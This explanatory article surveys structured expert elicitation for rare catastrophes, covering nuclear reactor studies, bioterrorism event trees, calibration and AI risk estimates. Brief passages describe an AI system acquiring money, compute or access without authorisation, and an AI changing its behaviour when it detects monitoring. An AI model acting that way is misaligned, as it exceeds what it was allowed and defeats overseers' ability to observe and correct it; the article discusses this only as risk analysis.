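# Structured expert elicitation for the probability of rare technological catastrophes

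## Why experts are asked for the probability of events that have hardly ever happened

Structured expert elicitation is a family of documented procedures for obtaining probabilities or quantities, with their uncertainty, from several specialists. Engineers, regulators and health officials use it when they have to make a decision but too few events have been recorded to estimate a probability from them. Expert knowledge is more or less the only good source of information on the safety of nuclear installations and the risk of terrorist attacks, two textbook cases, according to *Uncertain Judgements* by O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, the engineer Granger Morgan says the aim is to obtain carefully reasoned judgments about something uncertain in the experts' own field, and warns against using the method as a cheap substitute for doing the science.

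Many people now give probabilities for catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence, most without following any procedure. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes both. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) contrasts a 25% estimate of human extinction within a few decades, which it attributes to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, with an expert panel's estimates for an AI-related catastrophe, meaning roughly one that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. The panel's estimates were 0.3% by 2030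 and 2% by 2050.

The estimates range from 0.3% to 25%, a factor of about eighty, but they are for different events and deadlines. Some real disagreement remains after allowing for this. Extinction can't be more probable than a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, because any event that causes the first also causes the second. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for extinction, and by an earlier deadline than the panel's, yet it is at least five times the panel's 2% for the broader event. Amodei's 25% is harder to compare, because his deadline of "a few decades" might fall well after 2050.

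A regulator setting a safety requirement needs to know which event a probability refers to, by what date, on what evidence, and how far new evidence would move it. A bare percentage includes none of this, and Harford suspects that many such forecasts serve as small talk or bids for attention. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts was to tie each one to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait, but Harford points out that waiting is a poor way to test a forecast of human extinction.

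### Why counting fails

The obvious way to learn how often something fails is to observe it many times and count the failures. For rare events the count is usually zero, but few people would call an operation perfectly safe because the first 300 patients survived it. It is more useful to ask how high the risk could be and still plausibly produce no failures.

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. This gives the rule of three, which says that after n trials without a failure, 3/n is an upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. For 300 trials the bound is 1%. They cannot exclude a risk of 1%, because a procedure with that failure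 rate would still get through 300 trials without a failure about one time in twenty.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule of three when they read reports of keyhole operations with no deaths. The rule also applies to history, with each year as a trial. A hundred years without a given catastrophe puts an upper bound of 3% on its annual probability, which compounds to about 26% over a decade. Such a record would therefore be consistent with a risk as high as any of the figures quoted above, and AI's record is shorter than a century.

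Sampling alone takes an absurd number of trials to show that a risk is very small. For example, it takes roughly three billion runs without a failure to show that a program fails at most once in a billion runs (*How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, 2026). If a proof covers all but a thousandth of the cases the program will meet, only the remaining cases need sampling, and three million runs are enough. Nobody has a comparable proof for most of what could go wrong in a society.

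*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. The tests work well for common harms. If 299 prompts produce no harmful output, testers can rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence. A clean run of 520 prompts, the size of one widely used test set, leaves an upper bound of about 0.57%. The tests provide much weaker evidence about lower rates. A clean run of 520 multiplies the odds that a model misbehaves once in 1,000 prompts, rather than once in 2,000, by only 0.77. For rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds of a given rate relative to half that rate.

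Kaur also describes a solution, building tests that better distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose a testing campaign would elicit harm from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. If one such campaign found nothing, that would be as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at the one-in-a-thousand rate. But these percentages are invented for illustration, and for a kind of model nobody has seen yet, someone would have to estimate them by judgment.

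Counting also requires past trials to resemble the next one. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood...* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), which reviews estimates for threats of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, describes several ways this can fail. Laboratory safety standards rise, so old accident rates may be too high for today. Air travel and crowded cities may make old epidemic rates too low. Some catastrophes would have left no one to record them, so their absence from the record proves little. Near misses, such as an asteroid passing close to Earth, can help, but an analyst must still judge how near each miss was.

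When an event is conceivable but has not yet happened in the data, statisticians call estimating its probability a zero-numerator problem. The usual Bayesian treatment starts from a prior, a probability distribution expressing what one believed before seeing the data, and uses the data to revise it. Choosing a prior that expresses ignorance does not avoid judgment, because there are several such priors and they give different estimates. After 300 trials without a failure, one standard choice gives an average failure rate of 1 in 302 and another gives 1 in 602. The first estimate is about twice the second, whereas with thousands of failures on record the two would be nearly identical.

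*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends putting everything one knows into the prior, and being candid rather than conservative. Relying on a conservative upper bound can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a new operation has had no deaths in 100 cases, which puts the upper bound on its death rate at 3%, and an old one is known to kill 2% of patients. A hospital that compares 3% with 2% will keep the old operation, even if its surgeons are convinced by everything they know about anatomy that the new one is safer.

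### What a probability means without a count

A probability based on judgment is a subjective probability, meaning a person's degree of belief that something is true or will happen. The idea goes back at least to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926. An engineer who says that a new type of valve has a 2% chance of sticking in its first year is reporting a belief, perhaps based on similar valves and the physics of the seal. Another engineer may say 5% without either having made an arithmetic error. Their disagreement doesn't make the numbers arbitrary. For this reason, Brownstein, Louis and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Expert Judgment in Statistical Inference and Evidence-Based Decision-Making*, avoid the word "opinion" and reserve "judgment" for an assessment that draws on knowledge and evidence. They recommend that scientists record every such judgment and the reasons for it.

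A single probability can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Nobody can know where the ball will land before a fair roulette wheel spins. This is chance variation, which the University of Dundee's *Types of uncertainty* calls aleatory uncertainty. Doubt about whether somebody has rigged the wheel is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that a mechanic could resolve. The distinction matters for rare catastrophes because most of the doubt about them is usually epistemic. An expert who gives a probability of 1% may mean that the danger is well understood and strikes one time in a hundred, or that disaster is nearly certain if some theory is true and the theory has a 1% chance of being true. Research would barely change the first estimate but could move the second to 0 or to nearly 100%.

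Experts' probability estimates for rare events often differ by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Beard and his co-authors found an extreme case in the debate over laboratory research that makes influenza viruses more transmissible. Two sets of scientists estimated the chance that such research would cause a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, in which a laboratory worker catches the virus and containment then fails, but the numbers they put into it were judgments. Their answers differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, as if one had said 1% and the other less than one in a billion.

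For a quantity, such as a travel time or a number of casualties, experts give quantiles, which are values they judge the truth to fall below with a stated probability. A taxi driver might give 40 minutes as the 50% quantile, or median, for the trip to the airport and 90 minutes as the 95% quantile, expecting one trip in twenty to take longer. People find the outer quantiles hard to estimate. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, put a question like this to participants in a training course. Their first answer averaged about 90 minutes whether it was meant to be a 95% bound or a time they were "almost sure" not to exceed.

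Calibration is how well the probabilities given to statements match how often those statements turn out to be true. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about one in ten of them. O'Hagan reports that in some studies the intervals people called 95% certain contained the true value as little as 65% of the time, though he adds that the researchers may have picked questions with surprising answers. Calibration can be judged only over many answers. If an expert gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and it happens, that one case cannot show whether the expert was badly wrong or merely unlucky.

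### What makes an elicitation structured

Beard and his co-authors reviewed 66 sources that estimated the probability of an existential hazard. Forty-five per cent of them, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's subjective opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Most of these judgments followed no set rules.

A workshop that O'Hagan ran in July 2014 for a project commissioned by the UK Department of Health illustrates the rules. Five experts, including a statistician, an epidemiologist and a director of public health, estimated the number of long-term illnesses, such as diabetes and heart disease, among people aged 85 and over in 2035. O'Hagan advises against inviting anyone who will defer to another guest. The question was put in writing first, and all five experts had to agree on its definition. They spent the morning on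 training, a practice run and a dossier of the evidence. Each expert then wrote down a range and quantiles in private before the group compared answers and argued. A facilitator recorded what was said in the discussion, but not who said it. Under a rule fixed beforehand, the group had to combine its answers by agreeing on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after listening to the discussion. Other procedures average the experts' answers instead of requiring agreement.

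A single person's remark has none of these features, and an opinion survey has some. In October 2005, a survey asked experts for the probability that the H5N1 bird flu virus would become an efficient human-to-human transmitter within three years. It defined "efficient" as able to pass through at least two generations of human infection. The Issues in Science and Technology article *Communicating Uncertainty* reproduces the question, which was precisely worded. But experts in a survey normally don't have to defend their numbers or hear reasons to change them, and the organisers report the median.

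Medians have another oddity, which Beard and his co-authors mention. Suppose three people each estimate the chance that superintelligence arrives and the chance that it would then destroy humanity.

| | Arrival | Extinction, given arrival | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Second person | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Third person | 10% | 90% | 9% |

Multiplying the two median answers gives 50% × 50%, or 25%. Multiplying each of the three people's own answers first, and then taking the median, gives 9%. The survey's headline figure depends on whether its organisers take the median before or after multiplying, so they should specify the order in advance.

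The review also rated ten methods on a scale from very low to high. Five of them bear most directly on the choice between a remark, a survey and an elicitation:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| One person's judgment | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaged survey | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
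| Experts weighted by past performance or similar | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Elicitation with training, discussion and revision | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

These are the reviewers' informal ratings and do not measure accuracy. There is less evidence on accuracy than some handbooks' confident tone suggests. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reports that recommendations on almost every choice of method lack empirical support, and O'Hagan says that nobody can yet tell which of the leading protocols is best. A proper trial would need to assign many real experts at random to different protocols and ask them questions whose answers later became known. For now, the main reasons to use a structured protocol are that it guards against known faults and leaves a written record that lets outsiders check the result.

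Four procedures recur in the literature. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s for American defence research, collects anonymous answers in several rounds and shows participants the group's answers and reasons between rounds. The IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate") came from conservation biology and environmental risk analysis in the 2010s and takes private estimates before and after a discussion that need not end in agreement. The SSHAC process, which the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee published in 1997 for US nuclear plants, is meant to represent the full range of defensible technical views on an earthquake hazard. The Classical Model, which Roger Cooke developed in engineering risk analysis in the late 1980s, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the analyst knows.

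Autonomous resource acquisition is when an AI system obtains money, computing power, accounts or access that no authorised person gave it or approved. It is a good test case for structured expert elicitation because AI systems change too fast for past incidents to be a reliable guide to how likely future ones are, but several of the steps involved are concrete enough for experts to define and laboratories to test.

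## Defining the event and breaking it into steps

On 28 March 1979 part of the fuel in a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, melted, but the public received no significant dose of radiation, according to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel 2016), a history from the US nuclear regulator. Suppose someone had asked two engineers a year earlier for the probability of a serious nuclear accident in the United States by 1980. If one took "serious" to mean melted fuel and the other took it to mean deaths among the public, the accident would have counted only under the first definition. The engineers could have given very different probabilities even if they agreed on everything about reactors.

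The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, shows how much an estimate can depend on the definition of the event. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and the chance of an accident that kills ten or more people within about a year at 1 in 3,000,000. Either might be called a serious accident, yet the same team using the same model gave them probabilities 150 times apart. The estimate also depends on how many reactors the definition covers. For a hundred reactors, the chance of a core melt is about 1 in 200 a year.

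A question that experts can answer needs an event, a threshold, a time span and a way to tell whether the event happened. "Will there be a major bioterrorist attack?" has none of these, and a version that has all four is "Will a deliberate release of a pathogen kill at least 100 people in the United States before 1 January 2031, by the federal health agency's published count?" Someone must still decide whether an outbreak of unknown origin was deliberate, and the question should name that person or body in advance.

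Even a technical term such as "system failure" can be ambiguous. During a test, engineers found that a German reactor's emergency shutdown system did not work, though nobody had needed it at the time. The US regulator's staff counted this as one system failure in 659 reactor-years, a rate of about 1.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, pointed out that a broken shutdown system does harm only if the reactor needs it before someone repairs it. With monthly tests, a fault lasts about two weeks on average, so the system is out of action for 0.0015 × 2/52 of the time. The chance that it fails when needed is therefore about 6 in 100,000, roughly a twenty-fifth of the staff's figure.

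Readers can also misunderstand an answer, as some did when they took the medians in WASH-1400 for means. Calculating expected deaths requires the mean, which was higher than the median because the study's distributions were log-normal. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve, and the probability itself has a long upper tail that raises the mean. The study stated its uncertainty as a factor of 5 in either direction. If those limits are the 5% and 95% quantiles, the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln 5 / 1.645, or 0.98, and the mean is e^(0.98²/2), or about 1.6, times the median.

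### An event tree and a fault tree

WASH-1400, directed by the MIT nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated the chance of a core melt by breaking the accident into steps. The team needed this approach because the operating record was too short to rule out a much higher chance. American plants of the type under study had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, so by the rule of three the annual chance per reactor could have been as high as 1.5%, or 300 times the figure the study eventually published. The study took 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars.

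An event tree starts with something going wrong and works forward. Lochbaum (2017), in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, begins a simple one with a burst pipe that drains cooling water from the reactor. The tree then divides according to whether the emergency cooling works. If it fails, the fuel melts, and the tree divides again according to whether the surrounding building holds long enough for most of the radioactive material to settle inside. Here is such a tree with invented probabilities:

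| What follows a burst pipe (1 in 1,000 a year) | Calculation | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | 0.001 × 0.99 | 990 in a million |
| Cooling fails, building holds | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 9 in a million |
| Cooling fails, building fails early | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in a million |

The paths cover every case and cannot overlap, so their probabilities add up to the chance of a burst pipe. Each probability after the first is conditional on the path so far. The 10% is the building's chance of failing with molten fuel inside, which may be far higher than its chance of failing on an ordinary day.

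A fault tree starts from a failure and works backward to its causes. It can supply the 1% for failed cooling. Suppose the cooling fails if the power goes out, an operator switches it off by mistake, or both of its pumps break down. An "or" gate joins these three causes because any one of them is enough. An "and" gate joins the two pump failures because the cooling needs only one working pump. At an "and" gate the analyst multiplies the probabilities, so if each pump fails 1% of the time, independently of the other, both fail 0.01% of the time. At an "or" gate the analyst can add the probabilities when they are small. With 0.5% for the power and 0.5% for the operator, the total is 1.01%. The exact figure, one minus the chance that none of the causes occurs, is 1.007%.

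Pumps, valves and operators fail often enough to leave records, which Rasmussen's team used to estimate the probability of an accident that no commercial plant had suffered. Many of the records came from outside the nuclear industry, so someone still had to judge how a valve from an ordinary factory would behave in the heat and steam of a reactor accident. The yes-or-no branches also simplify how things fail, since, as Lewis and colleagues observed, a valve sometimes only leaks and fires vary in size.

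### When backups fail together

Multiplying probabilities at an "and" gate is valid only if the failures are independent. Two pumps that come from the same factory, sit in the same room and have the same mechanic do not fail independently. Suppose each still fails 1% of the time, but a tenth of those failures have a cause that disables both pumps. Both then fail from the shared cause 0.1% of the time. Each pump also fails by itself 0.9% of the time, and these separate failures coincide 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%, of the time. In total, both pumps fail about 0.11% of the time, roughly eleven times the 0.01% for independent pumps.

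| Share of each pump's failures that have a common cause | Two pumps both fail | Three pumps all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

In the 10% row, a third pump is hardly worth buying. Halving the rate at which the two pumps fail separately lowers the risk only from 0.108% to 0.102%, while halving the rate at which a shared cause disables both lowers it to 0.058%. An analyst who carefully elicits 1% for each pump but never asks how often they fail together has missed the number that most affects the risk.

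This mistake embarrassed the Atomic Energy Commission, the regulator's predecessor, in the 1960s. Bartel recounts that a contractor hired by the Commission estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run for an average of about 700,000 times the age of the universe between accidents. The Commission attributed much of the error to common causes and did not publish the estimates.

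Rasmussen's team knew that failures might not be independent but had no good way to account for this. Control rods stop the nuclear reaction when they slide into the core, and the team wanted to estimate the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods were independent, all three would fail once in 10¹² attempts. If all three failed on 1% of the occasions when one did, they would all fail once in 10⁶. The team treated these two results as bounds and took their geometric mean, √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶), or 10⁻⁹. Lewis and colleagues, who reviewed the work, wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind", and would have preferred a range with sensible bounds to any single number. The lower bound was implausibly low and should not have reduced the estimate. The arithmetic mean of the same two numbers is about 5 × 10⁻⁷,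 which is 500 times higher.

Common causes are also easy to leave out, because they cut across the systems that the diagram separates. On 22 March 1975, while the WASH-1400 team was finishing its report, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several supposedly independent safety systems at once. The builders had broken the rules for keeping cables apart. At the worst point, the only source of fresh cooling water was a pump meant for another purpose. WASH-1400 had not treated fire as an important cause of accidents. On the other hand, the operators saved the reactor by improvising, and most of the study's calculations did not allow for improvisation either.

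One technical remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each item has a table of its probabilities given the states of the items that influence it. The mechanic can then appear as one item that affects both pumps. This represents the dependence between the pumps, but someone still has to estimate it. Beard and colleagues rate these networks high for handling uncertainty and fault trees low, but they warn that with sparse evidence the modeller's initial probabilities can strongly affect the result.

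### Why the reviewers distrusted the error bounds

A factor of 5 in either direction gives a range for the core-melt estimate of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor per year. After a year's work, the Lewis group could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but it was certain that the range was too narrow. The group praised the method and thought the regulator should use it more, but criticized how the team had handled uncertainty.

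The analysis left out some of the uncertainty. The upper and lower control-rod bounds differed by a factor of a million, but the team used a single number in later steps. It also studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to about a hundred. Many of those other reactors lacked an automatic pump cut-off, which had reduced the calculated chance of one type of core melt tenfold in one of the two studied.

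The team had also chosen experts who were too alike. To predict deaths from radiation, the study needed the dose that would kill half of the people exposed to it if they received good supportive care. It used 510 rads. Lewis and colleagues found that specialists' values ran from perhaps 400 to 600 rads, and that using 400 would roughly double the predicted deaths while using 600 would roughly halve them. They concluded that the study's health advisers did not represent the full range of scholarly opinion, which made the stated uncertainty too small. A successor study, NUREG-1150, gave expert panels a much more formal role.

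In at least one case, the team assigned a probability to a failure that had a simple mechanical cause. Four relief valves at Browns Ferry stopped working five and a half hours into the fire because their shared air supply ran out. The team fitted a standard formula for random failures to this one time and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. The reviewers noted that the same formula would give a car that goes 250 miles on one tank of petrol roughly a one in seven chance of going 500 on the next.

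*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, from the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, disputed part of the criticism. It argued that the WASH-1400 results were too low by a factor of less than 4 at most, and were more likely too high. If so, the true values were within the published range. In January 1979 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any endorsement of WASH-1400's executive summary.

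The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. By the study's figure for a hundred reactors, the chance of a core melt between the study's publication and the accident was less than 2%. One partial melt is too little evidence to tell whether the estimate was wrong or the accident was bad luck. But the study's trees were better for identifying important accidents than for estimating their risk. The accident was a small loss of coolant, a type that WASH-1400 had found to matter much more than engineers supposed. Bartel quotes Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, as saying four decades later that the study had missed no important accident sequence.

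### What splitting a question does to the answer

Rasmussen's team judged the probabilities of individual steps towards a core melt, many of them familiar to engineers, and nobody on the team offered a personal probability for the melt as a whole. Lewis and colleagues thought this reasonable. They compared it to horse racing, where the final odds are also subjective but closely match the results over the long run. They were warier of steps nobody had experienced, such as the rupture of the steel vessel around the core.

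In experiments reported in *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) compared direct estimates of a quantity with estimates that people built up by multiplying its parts. Splitting the quantity improved accuracy when it was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but otherwise often made the estimates worse. Rare catastrophes are also extreme and uncertain, so splitting may help with them. But the experiments used quantities with known answers, and people may know the parts of such quantities much better than the steps towards an unprecedented disaster.

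Multiplying the probabilities of the steps corrects a common error, which is to overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen. In an experiment that Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1973, most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The first bet wins 48% of the time and the second 50%. People seem to start from the 90% and not adjust down far enough.

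A long chain can produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. Suppose a disaster takes ten steps, each with a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened. Its probability is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. An expert who cautiously says 80% at every step gets 11%, although no single answer looks unreasonable. Experts may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. A terrorist group that has already obtained and grown a dangerous pathogen is much more capable than the average group, so it has a higher chance of managing the next step. A chain also describes only one route, so if the same disaster could happen in other ways, the product is too low even when every number in it is right. Models of AI risk that multiply the probabilities of several steps can have the same errors.

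Listing more routes to an event raises the total probability people assign to it. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. The average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate probabilities for heart disease, cancer and any other natural cause, and these added up to 73%. Naming a cause brings to mind examples that people overlook when given only the general category.

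People are also poor at noticing what a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, ending with a branch for "all other problems". With the full diagram, people gave that last branch about 8%. When the researchers removed several major causes, it should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. The designer of a tree can therefore change the estimate substantially just by choosing which causes to list. One safeguard is to ask experts for the total probability both directly and step by step, and to have them explain any large gap between the two.

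Analysts also need to combine the uncertainty in the steps. Beard and his co-authors caution that multiplying all the upper limits together exaggerates the range, because several steps will rarely all be at their worst. If three steps are each uncertain by a factor of 10 either way, multiplying the limits gives a factor of 1,000. If the errors are independent and log-normal, the factor is 10^√3, or about 54. But a pessimistic expert who estimates all three steps may be too high on every one, in which case the errors are dependent and the factor is closer to 1,000.

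### When the attacker reacts

Event trees can include attackers' choices as well as mechanical failures. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed a bioterrorism risk assessment in which analysts put experts' probabilities into an event tree. The National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) includes a diagram of the method. The tree covered how often attackers would begin a plot, which target and biological agent they would select, how they would produce and spread the agent, and whether anyone would detect them. Separate models estimated the spread of disease, the medical response and the harm. The department used the results to rank the agents.

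A National Academies committee that reviewed the work argued that event trees alone are not enough for terrorism, because terrorists are intelligent adversaries who make decisions in pursuit of their own goals (*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment and Adding Risk Management*, a chapter of the committee's report). If an expert gives a 70% chance that terrorists will choose a certain target and the government then protects that target, the 70% no longer applies. An AI system that changed its behaviour when it detected monitoring would pose the same problem.

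In a made-up example, an attack on target A would succeed 60% of the time and an attack on target B 40%. Experts think there is a 70% chance that attackers would choose A, so the overall chance of success is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40%, or 54%. The government then hardens A until an attack there would succeed only 10% of the time.

| Assumption about the attacker | Chance of choosing B after A is hardened | Chance that the attack succeeds |
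|---|---|---|
| Branch probabilities stay fixed | 30% | 19% |
| Experts give new probabilities for the new defences | 80% | 34% |
| Attacker always takes the better target | 100% | 40% |

With fixed branches, the defence appears to cut the risk by almost two thirds. If the attacker knows about the defence and can switch branches, the risk falls by about a quarter, from 54% to 40%.

The middle row shows one way to keep the event tree. Analysts can ask experts how likely each attacker choice is under each defence the government might adopt, instead of asking once and reusing the answer. This multiplies the number of questions and relies on experts to foresee how attackers would adapt. The bottom row is the simplest game-theoretic model, in which the analyst calculates the attacker's best option instead of asking experts how likely each option is. But someone must still judge what attackers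 want, know and can do. A real group may be badly informed, or attached to a particular target for reasons unrelated to the chance of success.

Researchers later argued over both approaches. GIT Sicherheit's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis* lists several of their papers. Parnell, Smith and Moxley proposed a model for bioterrorism in which the defender prepares, the attacker picks the most damaging option still available, and the defender responds. In reply to the Academies' criticism, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues said that no single method was likely to be enough for such a new field, and that event trees would still be useful alongside other tools. Brown and Cox argued that even perfectly calibrated experts can give the wrong probabilities for an attacker's choices, because the attacker acts on different information and may have researched options that the defenders know little about.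 They recommended choosing defences that work across the range of things an attacker might do.

Suppose the government in the example could spread the same money over both targets instead of hardening A alone, so that an attack on either would succeed 35% of the time. This is the better choice against an attacker who always takes the better target, because that attacker would succeed 40% of the time if only A were hardened. In the fixed tree, however, hardening A alone looks much better, with a 19% chance of a successful attack compared with 35% for spreading the money.

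## Asking one expert for a very small probability

Every branch of an event tree needs a probability, and where no records exist, it has to come from an expert. Suppose a regulator wants the annual probability that an old earth dam will burst, and asks an engineer who knows dams of that kind. The figures in this example are invented, but the steps follow common practice.

### The interview, step by step

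The interviewer begins with practice questions, such as the heights of ten well-known dams, so that the engineer can see how often the true value falls outside the range she gives. Such questions may not prepare her to estimate chances like 1 in 10,000. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends exercises in simulated worlds that give people practice with probabilities below 1%. However, *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) describes improving people's calibration as difficult and often impractical, despite some successes.

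The engineer then reads a summary of the evidence, including how many similar dams have burst, over how many years, and what inspectors found at this one. The interviewer asks her to imagine 100,000 dams in the same condition and puts four questions about how many would burst within a year:

1. What is the lowest plausible number? (She says 1.)
2. What is the highest plausible number? (100.)
3. What is your best guess? (10.)
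4. How confident are you that the true number lies between your lowest and highest? (60%.)

The four-step format asks an expert for a lower limit, an upper limit, a best guess, and how confident they are that the limits contain the truth. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested it in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*. The older three-point format asks only the first three questions and fixes the confidence in advance, for example by asking for limits that the expert is 80% sure contain the truth. For the probability of a one-off event, the IDEA protocol also drops the fourth question, because nobody will ever observe a "true" probability to compare with the range.

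Next, the engineer writes down her reasons for each number. For the low figure, she may have assumed that the dam's drains still work, and for the high figure, that they are blocked. In that case, inspecting the drains might narrow the range more than asking a second expert would.

Finally, the interviewer checks whether her answers are coherent. A constant risk of 10 in 100,000 a year comes to about 1 in 1,000 over ten years. If she says 1 in 200 when asked about ten years directly, either she expects the dam to deteriorate or one of her answers needs revising. Karger and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks a war in the next three years is less likely than a war in one particular year of the three. These checks catch such mistakes, but coherent answers can still be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

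### Why the range comes before the best guess

People who state a best guess first may stay too close to it when they set their limits. To prevent this, interviewers ask for the limits first. They ask for each limit separately so that the expert considers why the number might be low and then why it might be high. The evidence that the order matters is weak. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, ran three experiments with 550 people, some of whom gave their best guess before the range and others after it. The order made little difference to accuracy.

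The evidence that people make their ranges too narrow is much better. Ranges that people call 90% certain typically contain the truth about half the time, and expertise doesn't seem to help. When IT professionals and university students gave ranges for facts about the IT industry and the university, those who knew a subject well centred their ranges closer to the truth but also made them narrower. As a result, their ranges missed the truth about as often as novices' ranges did.

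The four-step format seems to reduce the problem without removing it. In two of the Speirs-Bridge studies, 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health experts estimated rates of infectious disease, and in a third, 34 ecologists and biologists estimated populations of marine invertebrates. Across the three studies, 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time, an overconfidence of about 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). In the last two studies, the four-step format did better than the three-point format by 0.61 standard deviations (interval 0.04 to 1.18), so the real advantage could be close to zero.

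One possible reason for the improvement is that people are worse at some confidence levels than at others. David Budescu and Ning Du found in 2007 that people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges about right and their 50% ranges too wide. An expert who can choose her own confidence level doesn't have to give a 90% range.

Experts choose different confidence levels for their ranges, so an analyst has to convert the ranges to a common level before comparing them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues collected estimates and confidence intervals from nine cybersecurity experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) and found that the experts differed greatly in how confident they were in assessing their own uncertainty.

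The usual adjustment stretches each range in proportion to the confidence. To turn the engineer's 60% range into a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from her best guess to each limit by 90/60, or 1.5. Her lower limit is 9 below her best guess of 10, so the new one is 10 − 13.5, or minus 3.5 burst dams, which is impossible. The analyst can avoid this by stretching the range on a logarithmic scale. Each limit is a factor of 10 away from the best guess, and that factor becomes 10^1.5, or about 32, so the range runs from about 0.3 to 316 dams in 100,000. But if her uncertainty is log-normal, the correct multiplier on that scale is 1.95, which raises the upper limit to about 900, so two reasonable rules give upper limits that differ by almost a factor of three.

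### Why small probabilities come out too large

Best guesses for rare events also tend to be too high. Han and Budescu describe two causes, which Jonathan Baron and colleagues proposed in 2014. The first is that answers can't go below 0% or above 100%. Someone whose judgment varies by a few percentage points around a true chance of 1% might answer 4% but can't answer −2%, so the errors don't cancel out. The second is that people shift their answers towards 50% when they feel they are missing information. Both causes also make estimates of probabilities near 100% too low.

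Zihlmann (2026) found in *Compressed Beliefs* that the way a question divides the possible outcomes also affects the answer. He asked 101 people, in groups of four, how likely they were to have ranked first in their group. Those who chose between "first" and "not first" gave an average of 38%, while those who divided 100% among the four ranks gave first place 22%. The same effect appeared with sports bets (46% against 38%). It also appeared in a German central bank survey of 2,477 people, where the average probability of inflation between −2% and 2% was 9% under one layout and 6% under the other. Rewards for accuracy did not remove the effect.

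Zihlmann models a reported probability as a mixture of what the person believes and a default that gives every category an equal share:

reported probability = (1 − α) × belief + α × default

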